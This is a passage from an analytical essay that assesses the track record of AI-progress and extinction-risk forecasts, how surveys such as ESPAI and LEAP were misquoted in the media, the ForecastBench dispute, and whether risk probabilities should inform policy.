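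According to Todd, the public and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most over the eighteen months to October 2026, AI experts did better, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He suggests that when the company heads said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. Todd has a stake in the result, since he had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. But he publishes his own failures along with everyone else's, and the scores aren't in dispute.

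### Forecasts that held and milestones that came late

Not every group underestimated AI. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about the end of that year. They were an unusual group, mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

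| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
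| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks excellent, but many respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. They had much less progress left to predict. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that AI had already passed by the end of 2024.

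The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger from its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if respondents had answered 50% each time. The least accurate forecast was for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where respondents doubted that AI would give novices much help. The biology experts had similarly underestimated AI on the virology test.

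Forecasts of AI's wider economic effects have held up better. Todd says he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Most LEAP panelists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the real figure was 5.7%. Revenue forecasts were further off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. That is only about a third of 1% of the US economy, so it is compatible with a small effect on GDP.

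Predicting that the economy will carry on as usual is also fairly easy, and the "no change" rule did well in the XPT for the same reason. Someone who forecasts no visible effect every year will be right until the year one appears, so these successes are weaker evidence of skill than a correct forecast of a change would be.

The researchers ESPAI surveyed have sometimes expected progress too soon. In 2016 their median forecast was that AI would beat the best human players at new levels of the video game *Angry Birds* within three years, but humans were still winning in 2019. Their median forecast for a robot that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker was six years, but in 2022 no robot came close to that speed. On the other hand, they thought AI would take about ten years to write a high-school history essay that deserved a good grade, and ChatGPT could do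 it within seven.

Checking forecasts before all of them have come due also biases the result. If someone predicts that AI will reach a milestone in 2054, we'll know the forecast was too pessimistic as soon as AI gets there, but we have to wait until 2054 to know it was too optimistic. Every known error on milestones that researchers expected decades from now is therefore an underestimate of AI. The Millennium Prize forecast was badly wrong, but such cases don't show that researchers always underestimate AI. Milestones whose dates have passed give a fairer test, and the 2016 forecasts for these were sometimes too early and sometimes too late.

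A better method is to choose a date, add up the probabilities respondents gave for each milestone being reached by then, and compare the total with the number AI has reached. If the probabilities for ESPAI's 39 tasks by the end of 2026 added up to 15, say, and AI could do 22 of them, the respondents would have underestimated the pace of progress overall. AI Impacts has the fitted curves needed for this. It is hard to decide which tasks count as done, because the survey asks when AI could feasibly do a task and nobody is responsible for judging whether it can.

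More of these forecasts can be checked soon. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model, without human help. Models that can finish three-hour software tasks 80% of the time are probably close to doing both, if they can't already.

### From test scores to the risk of extinction

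The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So even if people who predict next year's events well are also better at judging the distant future, these results don't show whether higher or lower estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust.

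This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill. When a measure is noisy, the correlation we observe is smaller than the real one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

Suppose a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected skill and the rest was luck. A true correlation of 0.25 would then show up as 0.125. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to count as significant, so the institute would probably have missed it. The XPT results rule out a strong link between accuracy and beliefs about risk, but not a modest one in either direction.

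The 38 questions also amount to far fewer than 38 independent tests. Scores on the AI benchmarks all rose together because language models improved. Other questions were about rare events that didn't happen, and nearly everyone who gave those a low probability will have scored well on them. If a participant was right about language models and wrong about hydrogen, those results may reflect only two judgments.

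AI Digest's survey had more respondents and a similar result. Epoch AI reports that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away.

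Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, so they probably also gave too little chance to powerful AI arriving early in the century. This isn't enough reason to ignore their low estimate of the risk of extinction, which was 0.38%. After the XPT, when the institute asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was still only 1%. If AGI came much sooner than 2070, there would be more time before 2100 for something to go wrong, and their estimate might rise towards the 3% they gave for extinction by 2200. That would be a large increase, and close to the AI experts' 3%, but still far below the 20% or 25% that the most worried participants in the adversarial collaboration gave.

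Forecasting whether fast AI progress would lead to extinction also requires judging whether AI systems would seek power and whether people would notice in time and be able to stop them. The XPT's benchmark questions didn't test forecasters' judgement on any of this. Even much smaller social effects have been hard to infer from benchmark scores. The forecasters who came within a point of the FrontierMath result expected half the revenue that AI companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. Epoch AI points out that benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with quick feedback and one job at a time, unlike real research on a program with millions of lines of code.

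Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock anticipated the problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, where they point out how hard it is to find short-range events that stand in for long-range ones. Superforecasters' short-range records don't solve this problem. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* warns that nobody has evaluated superforecasters over periods as long as the XPT's.

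The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when the institute can test whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, they will score 0.98 and 0.83 respectively (lower is better). If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01, and the question will hardly help show which group understood AI better.

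## How the results were reported and used

Writers have quoted forecasts of human extinction for years, although nobody can yet score them. According to AI Impacts, its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and the later rounds also attracted a lot of attention. Most people who hear about a survey never read the paper, so what they learn depends on which number a writer picks and how the writer describes it.

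### Which date writers quote

The 2023 ESPAI had two main timeline results, 2047 for all tasks (HLMI) and 2116 for all occupations (FAOL). Adamczewski checked which of them appeared in 20 articles that cite the survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven articles that gave a timeline result, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

Eleven of the other 13 cited the survey without using any of its numbers. One mentioned only the risk of extinction. The last, a white paper from the engineering standards body IEEE-SA, used the forecasts for two individual tasks, building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model.

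Seven articles is a tiny sample. All six writers who gave only one date chose HLMI. If each had picked by tossing a coin, that would happen about once in 64 tries, so a preference for the earlier date is probably real. But the share of writers who prefer it could be anywhere from a slight majority to nearly all. The articles also all date from 2024 and came from the top of a search engine's ranking, and we can't infer anything about newspapers from them.

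In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues give both dates but misdescribe the second. They lead with 2047, then give 2116 for full automation of labor, which they say "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". ESPAI had asked respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

This mistake makes an unexplained inconsistency look like a sensible forecast that machines will master every task by 2047 and then take another 69 years to spread through the economy. An official who read it that way might conclude that researchers expect society to have decades to adapt. Language models drafted most of the RAND report and human researchers checked the facts, but neither caught the error.

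Adamczewski recommends that anyone with room for only one sentence give two points on the curve instead of one date. His way of combining the answers gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He admits that this is still a simplification, because AI Impacts didn't ask anyone about either year.

Comparisons with the present can also mislead. The abstract of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the median forecast for 2030, that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours, as roughly four times the current level. But the panelists had seen a current level of 2%, from an early version of a working paper. A later version put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the Forecasting Research Institute used the midpoint, 4.1%, for this comparison. So the panelists thought they were forecasting a ninefold rise, and might have answered higher than 18% if they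 had seen the newer figure. The institute discloses this in the body of the report but not in the abstract. This is a smaller problem than the one in *Introducing LEAP*, which first presented vote shares as probabilities.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 many people repeated the claim that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The claim comes from the 2022 ESPAI, which asked two questions that could support it.

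AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* gives the average probabilities respondents assigned to the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence: 24% for extremely good, 26% for good on balance, 18% for neutral, 17% for bad on balance, and 14% for extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave it 10% or more.

The other was the loss-of-control version of the question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of respondents answered 10% or more. This is the likelier origin, since some versions of the claim include the phrase about our inability to control AI.

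AI Impacts contacted 4,271 authors from two machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 took part, and only about 150 answered the question about control. The "half of AI researchers" who gave at least a 10% chance were therefore about 80 people. The claim also leaves out disempowerment, which the question included, and generalizes from the 17% who replied to the whole profession.

It also leaves out the result for the general version of the question, which another group of about 150 answered with a median of 5%. A writer who had picked that version would have had to say that half of researchers give at least a 5% chance. Grace (2022) suggested that the results differ simply because separate groups answered the two versions and the median lies close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

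AI Impacts showed each version of the question to a randomly chosen fraction of respondents, but some people who checked the claim took the small number of answers to mean that four in five respondents had skipped it. Random selection makes the result less precise but doesn't favour worried people. With 150 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is wide but not a reason to throw the result out.

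Gizmodo covered the 2023 survey under the headline *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, which presents the median answer of a very divided group as their shared view. The article opens with a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the version of the question about control had a median of 10%. The article does quote the researchers' warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

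*Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, an article on the entertainment site BroBible, did better by copying the paper's abstract. The abstract reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. By then, saying that "half" of respondents gave such a chance was accurate only at the top of that range.

A Scientific American headline erred in the opposite direction, stating as fact that the survey "exaggerates" the risks. The researchers quoted in the article had good reasons to suspect a bias, but none of them had measured one.

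### The dispute over ForecastBench

One organiser's summary of its own results led to a public argument. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In LEAP's fifth wave, the institute asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute announced these results on 23 February 2026 and called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

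Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the full report gives a different impression from the announcement. According to a passage missing from the announcement, many forecasters thought AI was good at questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, but struggled with geopolitics. Others thought the design favoured AI because the human score stays frozen while new AI systems enter every two weeks. One respondent expected that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Forecasters who thought AI could beat the test without being better at forecasting overall would naturally predict that it would do so soon.

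In the institute's defence, its dates were right, and the same paragraph of the announcement said that the significance of the achievement "is debated". Not all superforecasters thought the test was easy, either. One wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". But while "bullish" fairly describes the score superforecasters predicted, it doesn't describe what many of them thought of AI's judgement, and readers of the announcement couldn't tell that superforecasters were among the main doubters.

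Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and the Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, so both have an interest in how AI compares with superforecasters. They were soon arguing again. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. The institute announced the result ahead of that date, in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, built by Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

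"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that accuracy is equal. The institute itself says that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters who made those forecasts worked largely alone and seldom updated them, though superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also suggests that AI systems may be copying market prices. When the institute showed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that the model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

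*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis, compared forecasters' performance on ForecastBench's market questions with the market price they had been given. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So neither the best AI nor the human baseline has been shown to improve on the public price on these questions. Good Judgment says, however, that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions, while an AI system that the *Financial Times* tested only matched it. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

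### Who has used the numbers

It is hard to find a decision that one of these forecasts changed. In the best-documented case, Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for harder tests of AI agents and cited the XPT to show that people with different intuitions can debate the existing evidence and still disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says in *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the tournament partly inspired this funding call. XPT forecasters had expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to settle their disagreement about AI's effects. The funder, which had also paid for some of the institute's work, used the finding that forecasters disagreed and that existing benchmarks wouldn't resolve the disagreement.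 This use of the results didn't depend on whether the risk of extinction was 0.38% or 3%.

The chief executive also says the institute has advised senior US national security officials, informed research at US and UK agencies, and given presentations to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office. Its work has also influenced AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, mostly through studies of biological and cyber risk. But a presentation to an agency isn't evidence that the agency did anything differently, and because the details are confidential, outsiders can't check which forecasts mattered or whether the resulting decisions were good.

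The chief executive was replying to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by someone who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year. The critic thinks forecasting hasn't proved very useful and that effective altruists should stop paying for it. The chief executive concedes that forecasting has had much less impact than hoped and that public evidence is hard to provide, but argues that this kind of research resembles collecting statistics, where the benefits are spread over many users and hard to trace.

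Reports written for officials cite ESPAI more openly. In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues address their recommendations mainly to US policymakers, but RAND is an independent organisation and began the study on its own initiative. One of Adamczewski's 20 articles, on the federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI emergencies, cites the survey but gives none of its numbers. The public record does not show, in any of these cases, that a government chose a policy because a survey result was 5% rather than 1%.

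### Whether risk estimates should guide policy

Some researchers think governments are right to leave such numbers alone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the case in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people with different beliefs could accept.
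2. A probability can provide one if it comes from a record of similar cases, from a well-tested theory, or from forecasters with demonstrated skill at such questions.
3. Extinction caused by AI has no record of similar cases and no such theory, and nobody can demonstrate skill at forecasting it.
4. Published estimates are therefore personal judgements expressed as numbers, and shouldn't determine policy.

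The third premise is the strongest, because we could learn little about someone's skill at forecasting rare disasters from even a long record. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and the true chance is 0.1%. The probability that none of them happens is 37% with the forecaster's figure and 90% with the true one. If none happened, that would be evidence for the lower figure by a ratio of only about 2.5 to 1, and we don't have a hundred cases for human extinction.

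The XPT's survey of college graduates shows that officials who used such numbers directly could justify very different budgets by choosing the format of the question. The graduates first estimated a 2% risk of extinction from AI by 2100, while others from the same sample gave 1 in 30 million when asked in odds. In a world of eight billion people, a hypothetical safety rule that removed a tenth of the risk would save 16 million lives on average under the first estimate and about 27 under the second.

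In reply to objections of this kind, Katja Grace has argued that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway. This challenges the second premise. A government that does nothing because no probability meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is acting as though the risk were small, and no track record or theory supports that belief either.

Narayanan and Kapoor still favor action, through policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. This approach works well for cheap precautions, such as requiring companies to report accidents, without anyone having to settle on a risk estimate. It helps less with a very expensive measure, such as halting frontier AI for a decade, which might be worth the cost if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.1%. Grace is right that someone has to guess the risk in that case, but the survey figures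 are a poor basis for the guess, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

Grace's other reply was that the surveys disproved the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which, if true, would be a good reason for the public to relax. This is a much safer use of the results, because it holds even if the forecasts are wrong. In 2023, 38% of the 2,704 respondents, or over a thousand authors from leading venues, gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Even if every researcher who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, those respondents would be about one in twenty of everyone AI Impacts contacted. The survey's questions about preferences don't depend on forecasting skill either. In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

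Sarma and colleagues suggest a way to use forecasts without relying on precise probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely one is, and governments could prepare for rapid AI progress the same way. They could also decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as an AI completing a software project that takes several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials would still have to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for, but they wouldn't have to settle whether the probability is 0.4% or 3%.

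Narayanan doesn't object to all expert forecasting. With 22 others, he co-wrote the 2025 report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which chose its experts partly because policymakers would be likely to consult them. Most of its questions are about things that someone will measure by a known date, such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030 (the median expert said 7%), self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips (20%), and the proportion of adults who use AI for companionship every day (15%). Most questions also have a present-day figure to start from. A government planning power stations could use the electricity forecast and later check how accurate it was.

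LEAP has since moved closer to what Narayanan criticised. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the ninth wave, in 2026, asked for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity. That question has most of the same problems as asking about extinction. Narayanan co-wrote the 2025 report, but that doesn't commit him to the later questions. The ninth wave did also ask what cybercrime losses Americans will report to the FBI in 2031. The median expert said $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, which a police force or an insurer could use for planning.

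The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.
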